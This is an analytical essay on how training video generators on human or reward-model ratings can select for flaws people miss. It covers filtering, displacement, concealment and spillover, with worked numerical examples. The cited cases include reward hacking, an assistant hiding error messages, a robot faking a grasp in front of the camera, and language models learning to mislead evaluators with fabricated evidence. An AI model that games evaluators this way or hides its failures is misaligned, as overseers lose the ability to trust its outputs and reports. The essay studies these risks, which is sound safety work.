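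These margins are wide enough to show that people could see a difference, although 300 judgements on 20 scenes are weaker evidence than 300 on separate scenes. Raters called 17.7% of comparisons equal on background coherence, but they may have missed differences in some of these. Watching two videos side by side could cause misses, since a rater looking at one sees the other only at the edge of vision. Replaying the videos would help, but neither He and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues report whether raters could do so.

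The raters' general preference for a video may also have affected their answers about its background. Software found fewer geometric errors in videos from a rival method, Epipolar-DPO, than in those from WorldAlign (0.215 against 0.264, where lower is better). Yet raters judged WorldAlign's backgrounds more coherent in 73.3% of comparisons and less coherent in 8.3%. He and colleagues argue that Epipolar-DPO scores well because it suppresses movement. That explains the software's result, but a background that barely moves should look coherent to people too. In each of the five comparisons, WorldAlign's win rates on the three questions were within nine percentage points of each other. This could be because raters mostly chose the video they liked and answered all three questions accordingly, or because WorldAlign was better in all three respects.

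Public video arenas collect far more votes. Visitors choose the better of two clips, and the site converts the results into ratings. Many arenas use a version of the Elo scale from chess, in which a model that wins a share p of its contests leads by 400 × log₁₀[p / (1 − p)] points. Suppose two models are identical except that one makes a certain flaw in every clip. If 35% of voters notice the flaw and vote against it while the rest choose at random, the model without the flaw wins 67.5% of the time and leads by 127 points. If 5% notice, it leads by 17 points. Millions of votes would measure that 17-point lead precisely, but nobody could tell from it that one model is flawed in every clip. Arenas also have little control over the size of visitors' screens or how closely visitors watch.

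### Metrics that agree with raters

Checking an automatic metric against human ratings can favour a bad metric over a perfect one. The earlier raters flag 35% of flawed clips and 10% of sound ones. If 80% of a model's clips are flawed, a metric that labels every clip correctly would agree with a rater on 46% of them (0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.90). A metric that calls every clip sound would agree on 70%, because raters flag only 30% of the clips.

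If developers fit a metric to human ratings, it can inherit the raters' blind spots more directly. In *World Consistency Score*, Rakheja, Ashdhir and colleagues (2025) propose a four-part score for whether objects persist, whether their spatial relations stay stable, whether events have plausible causes, and whether the picture flickers. To measure persistence, software tracks each object and calculates the share of frames in which it is visible after it first appears. A vase that appears with 100 frames left and vanishes for good after 50 scores 0.5. The researchers suggest making allowances for objects that leave the frame or pass behind something.

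Rakheja and colleagues would then choose the weight of each part by fitting the total to human preferences. If raters notice flicker but overlook vanished vases, the fitting will give flicker a large weight and persistence a small one, even if the tracker finds every missing vase. They published the design without test results, so this is a risk of the method rather than an observed problem. The design keeps the four scores separate, so a developer could still look at persistence alone.

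Zhou and colleagues did not fit their metric to ratings. They use a Fourier transform, which breaks a video into regular variations across space and time, to compare the pattern of motion in a generated video with that in the correct simulation. They report that the metric correlates highly with human judgement, but the correlation across their ten models is only about 0.49. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.86. After one type of training, the metric for the generator SVD rose from 2.75 to 3.15 while its human score barely changed (6.09 and 6.08). Raters may have missed a real improvement, or the metric may have risen because of something that does not matter. We cannot tell which from agreement figures, because neither the metric nor the raters have been compared with an independent list of errors.

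### A lower bound on flaws

A human evaluation can still show that a model has at least a certain share of flawed clips, if the evaluator has measured false alarms. Since the hit rate cannot exceed 100%, the flagging relation gives

q ≥ (r − f) / (1 − f)

If raters flag 30% of a model's clips and 10% of comparable clips without flaws, at least 22% of the model's clips are flawed, before allowing for sampling error. This minimum can be far below the true share, which was 80% in the earlier example, but missed flaws cannot push it above the true share. If the false alarm rate is unknown, the flags give no minimum, because every flag might be a mistake.

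An evaluator who knows the hit rate as well can estimate the share itself:

q = (r − f) / (h − f)

With a hit rate of 35%, the formula gives the correct 80%. But to measure the hit rate, the evaluator needs clips with known flaws, which may be easier to see than the unknown ones. If raters catch 60% of the known flaws, the formula gives 40%, half the true figure. If the known flaws are harder to see, the estimate will be too high.

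Zhang and colleagues' expert annotators found a glitch in 83.3% of third-person clips. The lower bound also helps to interpret this result, even though the annotators' false alarm rate is unknown. If they would report a glitch in 20% of flawless clips, at least 79% of the generated clips must have been flawed. If they would report one in half of flawless clips, at least 67% of the generated clips must still have been flawed.

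## Why might training on human ratings favour flaws people cannot see?

Training a generator on human ratings changes the generator, unlike using the same ratings only to evaluate it. The essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, on the Alignment Forum, warns that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) "will select for places where humans systematically overlook problems". A commenter objected that such training partly fixes problems and partly hides them, so its net effect is an open question.

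Training on human ratings may select for hidden flaws in at least three ways. It may remove visible flaws and leave hidden ones unchanged (filtering). It may make hidden flaws more common because the model uses its limited capacity to prevent visible ones (displacement). Or it may turn a flaw that people would have seen into one they miss (concealment). But training may also reduce hidden flaws, because a model that learns to avoid visible flaws may avoid some hidden ones too (spillover).

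### Filtering: discarding what raters notice

Suppose a visible flaw and a hidden flaw each occur in half of a generator's clips, independently of each other. Raters notice the visible flaw 90% of the time and the hidden one 10% of the time. The developer keeps only the clips in which a rater noticed nothing. If a flaw occurs in a share p of all clips and raters miss it with probability m, its share among the kept clips is

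pm / (1 − p + pm)

For the visible flaw this is 0.05 / 0.55, or 9%. For the hidden flaw it is 0.45 / 0.95, or 47%.

| | All clips | Kept clips |
|---|---|---|
| Clips with the visible flaw | 50% | 9% |
| Clips with the hidden flaw | 50% | 47% |
| Flaws per clip | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Hidden share of all flaws | 50% | 84% |

The kept clips have fewer visible flaws and fewer hidden ones. Hidden flaws make up a larger share of the total in the last row only because most of the visible ones are gone. The harm is that the developer can overestimate progress. A fresh rater would notice 0.13 flaws per clip in the kept clips, down from 0.50. That is a 74% drop, but the total number of flaws per clip, including hidden ones, fell by only 44%.

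If the developer trains the generator to imitate the kept clips and repeats the process, each round multiplies the odds of a flaw by m. After ten rounds, the visible flaw has almost disappeared and the hidden one has fallen to 26% of clips. A flaw that nobody ever notices stays at 50% in every round.

All this assumes that hidden flaws are unrelated to what raters like. If the flaws tend to occur with something appealing, filtering can make them more common. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, where the reward is 60% true quality and 40% irrelevant appeal.

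| Output | Share before training | True quality | Irrelevant appeal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, the reward looks like an excellent guide because its correlation with true quality is 0.88. Training then multiplies each output's probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the reward and a smaller λ means stronger training, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. Average quality rises from 0.74 to about 0.86 as output 1 displaces output 2. With stronger training, output 3 becomes the most likely because its reward is slightly higher, and average quality falls towards 0.4.

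*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) takes a similar approach to the general problem, modelling optimisation as keeping only the items that score above a threshold and then raising it. In the best case, the true goal rises to its maximum along with the score. In the "strong" case, the true goal falls to its minimum, as it does with the three outputs. People's preference for pendulums that swing too slowly is a plausible example of the strong case in video.

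### Displacement: a limited budget

Limited model capacity can make an unrelated hidden flaw more common, although filtering alone does not. Suppose a model has two units of capacity for preventing two flaws. Each flaw would occur in every clip if the model did nothing to prevent it, and each unit used against a flaw halves its frequency. As before, raters notice one flaw 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time.

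| Units on visible flaw | Units on hidden flaw | Visible flaw | Hidden flaw | Flaws per clip | Flaws noticed per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 35% | 71% | 1.06 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0 | 25% | 100% | 1.25 | 0.33 |

Training that minimises noticed flaws produces the result in the bottom row. Raters see a third fewer flaws, but the clips contain a quarter more, and every clip now has the hidden flaw.

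More capacity eventually relieves the problem. Once the visible flaw is down to one clip in nine, raters notice it no more often than a hidden flaw that occurs in every clip, so further effort raises ratings more when it goes towards the hidden flaw. In this model, reaching that point takes a little over three units of capacity. If raters never notice the hidden flaw, no amount of capacity will lead training to reduce it.

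Economists have studied the same problem in people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. Critics fear that these teachers will drill the basic skills that are tested and neglect untested qualities such as curiosity and creative thinking. In one version of the model, where effort on one task fully replaces effort on the other, the best bonus for the measured task is zero even if the measurement is perfect.

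Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more drastic result about AI systems. They assume that:

1. people care about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better
2. resources are limited, so at the limit a gain in one attribute costs something in another
3. each attribute has a minimum
4. the system's objective, the proxy, depends on only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L, and never changes
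5. the system eventually pushes the proxy as high as it will go.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state under these conditions, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. The proof is that if a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly to increase an attribute the proxy includes, so the state would not be final.

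That need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. The second theorem gives the condition under which optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually makes people arbitrarily badly off. Pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the states that are feasible and reach any given level of utility must form a closed and bounded set.) At least one missing attribute must also have a low enough minimum.

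One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total of 16, and none can fall below zero. Optimising the proxy at first raises total utility, which peaks at 20 when all four values are 5. But the system keeps optimising until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, for a total of 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

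For a video generator, each attribute would be freedom from one kind of flaw, and its worst value would be that flaw in every clip. The theorem predicts this outcome only if the flaw has no effect on ratings, the generator has no spare capacity, and training continues until nothing more can improve. Developers usually stop sooner, and often penalise a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that an incomplete proxy can help at first. Small gains in the proxy are real gains if it covers the attributes that yield the most utility for the resources they use and the system wastes nothing. They recommend that people update the proxy as priorities change, which works for flaws that people have found.

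Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove that an optimised system puts too little effort into any quality that nobody evaluates. If ratings supply a share g of what drives the system's behaviour, and the developer's true goals supply the rest, an unevaluated quality keeps only 1 − g of its proper weight, while every evaluated quality keeps more.

"Too little" here is relative to an ideal system with the same resources. Hidden flaws could become rarer during training and still be more common than in that ideal system, so the result does not show that training makes them worse. The proof also assumes that effort on one quality does not improve another.

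Training on ratings of one quality can worsen another, even when people can see both. *When Physical Preferences Meet Semantic Constraints* (2026) examines generators trained on pairs of videos, one more physically plausible than the other. The usual method assumes that the more plausible video also matches the prompt, but in over half of the pairs it does not. Training therefore improves the physics but loosens the match to the prompt. Developers can detect this loss by also asking raters about the prompt, whereas asking raters about a flaw they cannot see may not reveal it.

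### Concealment: hiding pays almost as well as fixing

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, and the software fails silently. Similarly, a generator can, without any plan to deceive, learn to produce clips whose flaws raters miss, because training makes high-scoring clips more likely whatever the reason for the score.

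Take a generator that is bad at keeping colours fixed. In 10% of its café clips the mug stays blue, in 60% it turns green in full view, and in 30% it turns green behind the customer's sleeve. Raters notice the change 90% of the time in full view and 10% of the time behind the sleeve, and the reward is minus the share who notice. The training rule from the three-output example then gives these results:

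| | Mug stays blue | Changes in full view | Changes behind the sleeve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Moderate training (λ = 0.3) | 29% | 9% | 62% |
| Strong training (λ = 0.05) | 71% | 0% | 29% |
| Strong training, if nobody notices changes behind the sleeve | 25% | 0% | 75% |

Moderate training doubles the number of hidden colour changes. This did not happen in the filtering example because the two flaws there were independent, whereas here they are alternative forms of one error. Hidden changes become more common, even though they never receive a higher reward than keeping the mug blue, because the generator already produced them three times as often and the penalty for them is small. Stronger training reverses the increase, but only if some raters notice the change.

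Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse a related problem, in which evaluators see only part of what happened. An evaluator observes something, forms a belief about what really took place, and judges by the average value of the possibilities. Let G be the true value of a sequence of events and G_obs the value it appears to have. Standard training then maximises G_obs. The paper defines two errors:

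overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs)

These errors lead to two kinds of bad behaviour, each defined relative to a reference policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it increases average overestimation and looks better to the evaluator as a result. It shows *overjustification* if it reduces average underestimation but actually performs worse, because the effort of proving its merits does more harm than good. The researchers compare overjustification to a PhD student spending a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next week's.

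The main theorem applies when the same events always produce the same observation. If the evaluator rates a suboptimal policy highest and an optimal policy lower, the suboptimal policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the optimal one.

In their main example, an AI assistant has installed a graphics driver and may now try to install a second program. The evaluator reads only a log. A failure that appears in the log costs 5 points. The assistant can also suppress error messages, in which case a failure leaves the same log as not trying at all. A hidden failure really costs 5 + r, where r is the extra harm of hiding it. On seeing the quiet log, the evaluator suspects a hidden failure with probability p, so the log looks as if it cost p(5 + r). Hiding therefore pays whenever

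p(5 + r) < 5, or p < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, the threshold is 83%, so an evaluator who thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant hid a failure still rewards hiding. If hiding does no extra harm, the evaluator would have to be completely certain to deter it.

Making evaluators more suspicious does not always solve the problem. If the installation would probably fail, the assistant should stop after installing the driver. But a very suspicious evaluator takes the quiet log as a sign of a hidden failure, so the assistant learns to attempt the installation and report the likely failure openly. This is called overjustification. A video generator might similarly learn to keep a mug in the middle of the frame throughout, with no sleeves, camera turns or passers-by to hide it. Raters could check the mug in every frame, but few directors would want such a clip.

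The comparison with video is imperfect because the assistant's evaluator never receives the missing information, while a rater has the green mug on the screen and can replay the clip. If we treat what the rater perceives as the observation, the same clip produces different observations in different raters, and the theorem no longer strictly applies. The theorem fits best where everyone misses the flaw. Like Wang and Huang's result, it compares the trained policy with the best possible one, so a policy may show deceptive inflation and still be better than before training.

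Developers may be able to correct for some of what raters miss. Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm exactly what the evaluator would believe after each observation. In three of four simulated cases, this led to the best policy where standard training had not. The fourth failed because different values for the hidden outcomes would have produced identical choices, so no number of ratings could have distinguished them. Similarly, if nobody ever notices that a mug has been swapped, ratings cannot show how much people would mind, even if the developer knows that raters miss the change.

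Wang and Huang also distinguish displacement from concealment, and conjecture that a sufficiently capable system will switch from neglecting what its evaluators can't see to making its output harder to evaluate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) provides some experimental support for concealment in text. Training on human feedback made answers more convincing to hurried raters but no more correct.

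### Spillover: when one repair fixes both

A generator that keeps track of the mug should stop it from vanishing in plain view and from changing while hidden behind a sleeve. So training can reduce both errors even if raters complain only about the first. Wang and Huang acknowledge this possibility, and say that neglected qualities may "free-ride" on effort the system puts into related ones.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give a condition for it. In their model of the teacher, the bonus for basic skills should be positive only if

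B₁ > B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking, respectively. C₂₂, which is positive, measures how quickly effort on higher-order thinking becomes more burdensome. C₁₂ is positive if work on one task makes the other harder, and negative if it makes the other easier. If C₁₂ is negative, the condition always holds, and rewarding basic skills, which the school can measure, also promotes higher-order thinking, which it can't measure.

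Even when one repair would reduce both flaws, training may not find it. Suppose both flaws again occur in half of clips. Better object tracking would halve both, while the same effort spent on a cosmetic patch would halve only the visible one. Tracking would therefore remove twice as many flaws. But raters would notice 0.25 flaws per clip with better tracking and 0.275 with the patch, so the two repairs would earn similar rewards. If tracking instead took more than about 17% more effort than the patch, spending that effort on patching would earn a higher score.

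Spillover should outweigh displacement and concealment when visible and hidden flaws have the same cause and removing that cause is about the easiest way to satisfy raters. Spare capacity makes spillover more likely. So do varied training scenes, because a patch that works for mugs may not work for hats, dogs and doors, whereas better tracking works for all of them. Spillover is least likely where raters mainly reward surface appearance, because making skin smoother doesn't correct the direction of a shadow.

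*LikePhys* (2025) measures how often a video model treats an impossible event as more likely than a matching possible one. Across the models tested, the rate of this error had almost no correlation with aesthetic quality (r = −0.05), though the paper suggests that smooth, flicker-free motion is a partial sign of good physics. A comparison between models can't show what happens when a developer trains one of them, but it gives little reason to expect that rewarding beauty will also improve physics.

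### Looking natural and being faithful

There is one setting in which looking natural provably conflicts with being right. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, study image restoration, where an algorithm receives a blurred, noisy or shrunken picture and estimates the original. *Distortion* is the average difference between the estimate and the original. *Perceptual quality* is how closely the algorithm's outputs, taken together, resemble natural images. An ideal observer who tries to tell the two apart succeeds with probability

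½ + ½d

where d is the distance between the two distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

Suppose a photograph is so degraded that the mug in it is equally likely to have been blue or green. Call blue −1 and green +1. A restoration algorithm minimises its average squared error by guessing 0, a murky colour in between, which gives an error of 1. But no real mug is murky, so the observer can tell that every restored picture is not an original. If the algorithm instead picks blue or green at random, its pictures look perfect, but half of them have the wrong colour, so the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2.

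Blau and Michaeli prove that allowing more distortion never worsens the best achievable naturalness, under any measure of distortion. For squared error, perfect naturalness requires at most twice the minimum error, so the mug example is the worst case. They also compared 16 algorithms that enlarge photographs fourfold. None was both highly accurate and highly natural, and the most natural-looking ones had typical errors about 40% larger than those of the most accurate.

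*Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) quotes an exact formula for squared error, which Freirich and colleagues derived in 2021:

D(P) = D* + (P* − P)²

D* is the smallest possible error, P* is how unnatural the most accurate estimate looks, and P is how unnatural the result is allowed to look, from P* down to 0. For the mug, D* and P* are both 1. Going halfway to perfect naturalness raises the error only from 1 to 1.25, and going the rest of the way raises it to 2.

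The same conflict affects compression. *Rethinking Lossy Compression* (Blau and Michaeli, 2019) shows that making the output look natural generally means using more data or accepting more distortion. In both settings, nothing in the picture reveals that the crisp mug is the wrong colour, so raters who never see the original will prefer it to the murky one.

Free generation is different because there is no original to match. Many cafés fit the prompt, and any mug colour the prompt allows is correct. Real footage both looks natural and obeys physics, so a generator does not have to sacrifice one for the other. The theorem's ideal observer also misses nothing, so output that perfectly matched real footage by that standard would contain no impossible swaps for human raters to overlook. For free generation, the trade-off is only an analogy and does not prove that pleasing raters must produce hidden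 flaws.

When a visitor to a simulated world looks back at a mug that has left the world model's memory, there is a right way for the mug to look, but the model no longer has that information. GameNGen has this problem when a player returns to a room after more than a few seconds. A model in this situation can produce a sharp guess or a blurry average of the possibilities, and people who rate the picture alone will prefer the sharp guess.

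### What an experiment could measure

In all four cases raters see fewer flaws after training, so researchers cannot tell from the ratings which process occurred. They also cannot tell from a rise in the share of remaining flaws that are hidden, because harmless filtering causes the same rise. They would need to count hidden flaws separately before and after training, for example in scenes where they know what should happen.

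| Effect | Hidden flaws per clip | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Unchanged or slightly fewer, if unrelated to what raters like | Discarding rejected clips from the original generator gives the same frequencies as training |
| Displacement | More | The increase shrinks or disappears in a generator with more capacity |
| Concealment | More, while visible flaws of the same kind fall | Errors move behind obstructions or away from where people look, and new raters catch a smaller share of that kind of error |
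| Spillover | Fewer than filtering alone would leave | The fall is largest for hidden flaws that share a cause with visible ones |

Better tracking and concealment can cancel each other out in the count of hidden errors. If better tracking removes 20 hidden colour changes per hundred clips and concealment adds 20, the total stays the same, and researchers could wrongly conclude that neither effect occurred. They would therefore have to record where and when each error occurs as well as how many there are. If a colour change that used to happen in plain view now happens behind a sleeve, that is evidence of concealment even if the generator makes fewer errors overall, provided that sleeves have not become more common in all its clips.

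## What happens when something is optimised against human or animal observers?

*PhyMotion* (2026) comes closest to an experiment that could separate these effects. The researchers trained two copies of Causal Forcing, a small video generator, on prompts about people moving. One copy learned to raise its score from VideoAlign-MQ, a reward model that rates motion quality based on human preferences. The other learned to satisfy a physics simulator.

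For the second copy, software reconstructs a 3D body from each clip and transfers the movement to a virtual human with realistic mass and joint limits. It then calculates three scores between 0 and 1. The joint score falls if joints bend too far or too fast, or if the body passes through itself. The contact score falls if the feet slide, sink into the floor or float, or if the person is too off-balance to stay upright. The force score falls if the movement would take impossibly large forces.

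| | Before training | Trained on VideoAlign-MQ | Trained on the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoAlign-MQ score | 1.241 | 1.549 | 1.313 |
| Joints | 0.927 | 0.916 | 0.982 |
| Contact | 0.739 | 0.753 | 0.809 |
| Forces | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.988 |
| Average of the last three | 0.871 | 0.872 | 0.926 |
| Dynamic Degree (amount of movement, 0–100) | 63.1 | 57.0 | 41.1 |

(The published overall scores for the two trained copies, 0.878 and 0.902, do not match the averages of their parts, but they put the copies in the same order.)

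The copy trained on VideoAlign-MQ got a much better score from the reward model, but its bodies obeyed physics no better than before. This looks like filtering, in which training doesn't change what the score doesn't measure. But people could probably see most of the missed errors when asked about them. Six annotators compared 1,200 pairs of clips for body structure, balance and natural motion, and their choices agreed with the simulator's scores about 80% of the time. The simulator's scores had a correlation of 0.38 with their judgements, compared with only 0.16 for VideoAlign-MQ's. Some errors may have been hidden from people too. In one clip, a baseball pitch looks reasonable, but the simulator calculates that no body could produce the forces it needs, although the 3D reconstruction could be wrong.

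The other copy was trained on the simulator's scores, so it predictably did well on them. Human ratings are better evidence, and people rated this copy 68 Elo points above the original generator, equivalent to winning about 60% of head-to-head comparisons. The researchers didn't have people rate the copy trained on VideoAlign-MQ, so we don't know whether people would have preferred it to the original or which of its errors they would have overlooked.

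Both copies also produced less movement, and the one trained on the simulator lost about a third of it. A person who barely moves has few chances to move in a physically impossible way. Some of the lost movement may have been jitter, because the language model Gemini judged that the simulator-trained copy completed the requested action in 21.5% of clips, up from 13.9%. But human judges also found 8% of clips too slow, up from 3%.

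### Raters who choose the still clip

Training on preferences often reduces movement in generated video, and the raters' own choices can be the cause. In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) trained a generator directly on people's choices, making preferred clips more likely and rejected ones less likely, with no reward model that could have introduced a bias. They generated two five-second clips for each of 30,000 prompts and asked people to pick the better one. Removing ties left about 10,000 pairs. Raters often preferred a clean clip in which little happened over a lively one with flicker or distorted limbs.

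The researchers then measured movement on two sets of prompts that call for a lot of motion. Dynamic Degree fell from 84.2 to 80.3 on one set and from 83.7 to 72.6 on the other, while scores for picture quality and consistency rose on both. In one example, the original generator gave a dancer deformed limbs. After training on preferences, the limbs looked right but the dancer hardly danced.

In a second version, the researchers made both clips in a pair from noisy copies of the same real video, so the two had roughly the same movement. Raters chose a winner for each second of video instead of one for the whole clip, and in more than 60% of pairs, each clip won at least one second. Training on these choices matched the earlier gains in quality and consistency with a third as many labelled pairs. The trained generator's videos also had slightly more movement than the original's (85.4 compared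 with 84.7).

The lost movement is an example of filtering in which an unwanted trait comes along with one that raters like. It is probably not displacement, because the same generator could produce clips that were both clean and lively once the comparisons stopped favouring stillness. Stillness is easy to see, so raters were accepting it in exchange for a clean picture. But a hidden flaw that tended to accompany clean pictures would spread in the same way without anyone noticing.

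The second version also provides weak evidence of spillover. On the first set of prompts, the score for consistency of the subject's appearance rose from 88.3 to 91.5. Movement did not fall, so stillness cannot explain the rise. But the score does not separate changes that people notice from changes they miss, so the gain may have come entirely from a reduction in visible flaws.

Raters don't dislike movement in itself, and a small study suggests that they choose it when it doesn't make the picture worse. In *Frozen by the Mean* (2026), ten people compared 40 pairs of clips, with one clip in each pair made using a method designed to restore movement. They preferred that method overall in 67%, 71% and 78% of comparisons on three generators, counting ties as half, and saw little difference in how natural the colours looked. These figures are rough because there were only 40 pairs.

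Clips can also lose movement when a model is fine-tuned without preferences. *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion* (2025) shows two test cases in which ordinary fine-tuning produced nearly static clips. The researchers suspect that the training footage contained little movement. In *DenseDPO*, by contrast, ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed the amount of movement.

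### Exploiting the reward model

A reward model adds errors of its own. In *GraftOOD*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) compared three algorithms for training the generator Wan2.1-1.3B to score well on HPSv3, a reward model that rates single frames for human appeal. Each clip's reward was the average score of its best 30% of frames, so it did not depend on how one frame led to the next.

| | HPSv3 score | Dynamic Degree |
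|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.70 | 48.61 |
| Flash-GRPO | 5.11 | 28.67 |
| DiffusionNFT | 7.23 | 14.24 |
| FlowAWR | 8.10 | 4.86 |

The algorithms that raised the score most also removed the most movement. Checking FlowAWR's clips with a second reward model would not have revealed the problem. Their score from VisionReward, which also learned from human preferences but was not used in the training, rose from 1.26 to 5.11. Agreement between learned evaluators is therefore weak evidence of quality, since they may miss the same flaws.

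A reward designed for motion doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Fu and colleagues found that training on VideoAlign's motion-quality score also reduced movement, and that adding a movement reward to HPSv3 slowed the decline without stopping it. Mixing in clips from other generators as examples worked better, bringing Dynamic Degree back to 44.41 while keeping most of the gain in HPSv3, at 7.32.

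Dynamic Degree can also mislead, because it measures how far the pixels appear to move, so a body that melts across the screen counts as moving. One method in the same study scored 58.26, higher than the original generator, but a basketball player's body became deformed in at least one of its clips.

If training continues against a fixed reward model, the generated video can get worse as the score improves. In *CoRe* (2026), the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742 over 1,000 steps, while Dynamic Degree fell from 68.1 to 27.8 and a measure of picture quality fell from 67.9 to 64.2. Halfway through, the reward model was scoring generated video above real footage. That run included a term that kept the generator close to real video. Without it, clips began to blur around step 15, developed a grid pattern by step 24 and collapsed by step 100. The reward kept rising as the clips visibly deteriorated.

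Reward models for video editing have a similar weakness. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026), optimising for a reward reduced movement by 55% with one method and 61% with another, while the clips matched their written instructions better. The researchers then used a simple classifier to test whether the reward model's internal features contained the information needed to detect the loss. From those features, the classifier could tell a completely frozen clip from the original 96.2% of the time, but for two milder kinds of suppressed motion it managed only 52.9%, close to guessing. This fits the earlier finding in *IsoVRBench* that people easily spot reused frames that reward models fail to detect.

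Still images show the same gap between reward models and people. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, collected 202 pairs of images in which people had judged one image sound and the other flawed. Eight existing reward models scored the sound one higher 39% to 68% of the time, counting ties as half. Generators trained on such rewards produced duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body fused with a bear's head.

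The researchers built an extra check for such flaws from about 200 example images. Its score did not rise meaningfully when they trained generators on the existing rewards alone, as we would expect from filtering when a reward does not measure a flaw. Training on a reward for human appeal alone raised realism on a separate benchmark from 0.36 to 0.45. Adding the check to that reward raised realism further, to 0.58, but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

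Developers can test whether training has exploited the reward model or human perception by showing the results to people who did not supply the ratings. If these new viewers reject clips that the reward model scores highly, training has exploited the reward model. If they accept those clips but a reliable instrument detects flaws in them, it has exploited human perception. New viewers would mostly reject frozen clips, grid patterns and fused bodies, so these are poor evidence that training favours flaws people cannot see, although they do show that training exploits gaps in the reward.

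### Training that improves physics

Preference training can also make video more physically plausible. In *Hierarchical Fine-grained Preference Optimization for Physically Plausible Video Generation*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained on comparisons at several levels, including the whole clip, its first and last frames, and the paths that things move along. They report better physical plausibility and overall quality. *MiMaAlign* (2026) reports that its method made videos from the generator CogVideoX-2B more physically plausible in every category tested, without lowering the generator's general quality score. The *WorldAlign* raters also preferred clips from a generator trained for consistency.

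So physics can improve without making appearance worse. But all three methods target physics or consistency directly, so their gains are not evidence that optimising for ordinary ratings would improve either.

Generators can also exploit rewards based on physical rules. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) describes training a generator to make thrown and falling objects accelerate as Newton's laws require. The generator could cheat by making the objects vanish, since a missing object doesn't move, and the researchers had to add constraints to discourage this. A viewer would notice the missing object at once, so a physics-based reward and a human rater may each detect cheating that the other misses.

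### A robot hand in front of the camera

The clearest visual case of training that fooled a person comes from robotics. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a system in which a person repeatedly watched two short clips of a simulated robot and chose the one that came closer to the goal. The system fitted a reward function to these choices, trained the robot on it, and showed the person the pairs of clips it was most uncertain about. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour to make.

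Another robot, which was supposed to grasp objects, learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. This is concealment, because the robot still failed to grasp the object and training made the failure look like success. Unlike in the frozen clips, the person was fooled as well as the reward model.

The OpenAI example is limited as evidence. OpenAI doesn't report how often the trick appeared or how many people it fooled, and the cause was different from change blindness or inattention. The person saw the scene from one angle with few clues to depth, so even a perfectly attentive viewer might not have known how far the hand was from the object. OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to make depth easier to judge. By contrast, if a mug turns green behind a sleeve, both colours appear on the screen and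 the rater still has to compare them.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

The largest experiment on people used text and computer programs, so it provides no direct evidence about vision. Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a language model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and did not tell the evaluators whether an output came from before or after training.

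The researchers trained the question-answering model once with a reward model based on people's judgements of answers and arguments, and once with one based on votes between chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a third reward model. Instead, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because they had noticed that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

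After the model's training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its outputs, although its accuracy barely improved. The table shows how often people judged a wrong output correct, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, votes between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
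| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators put in at least as much effort after training as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained models produced more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

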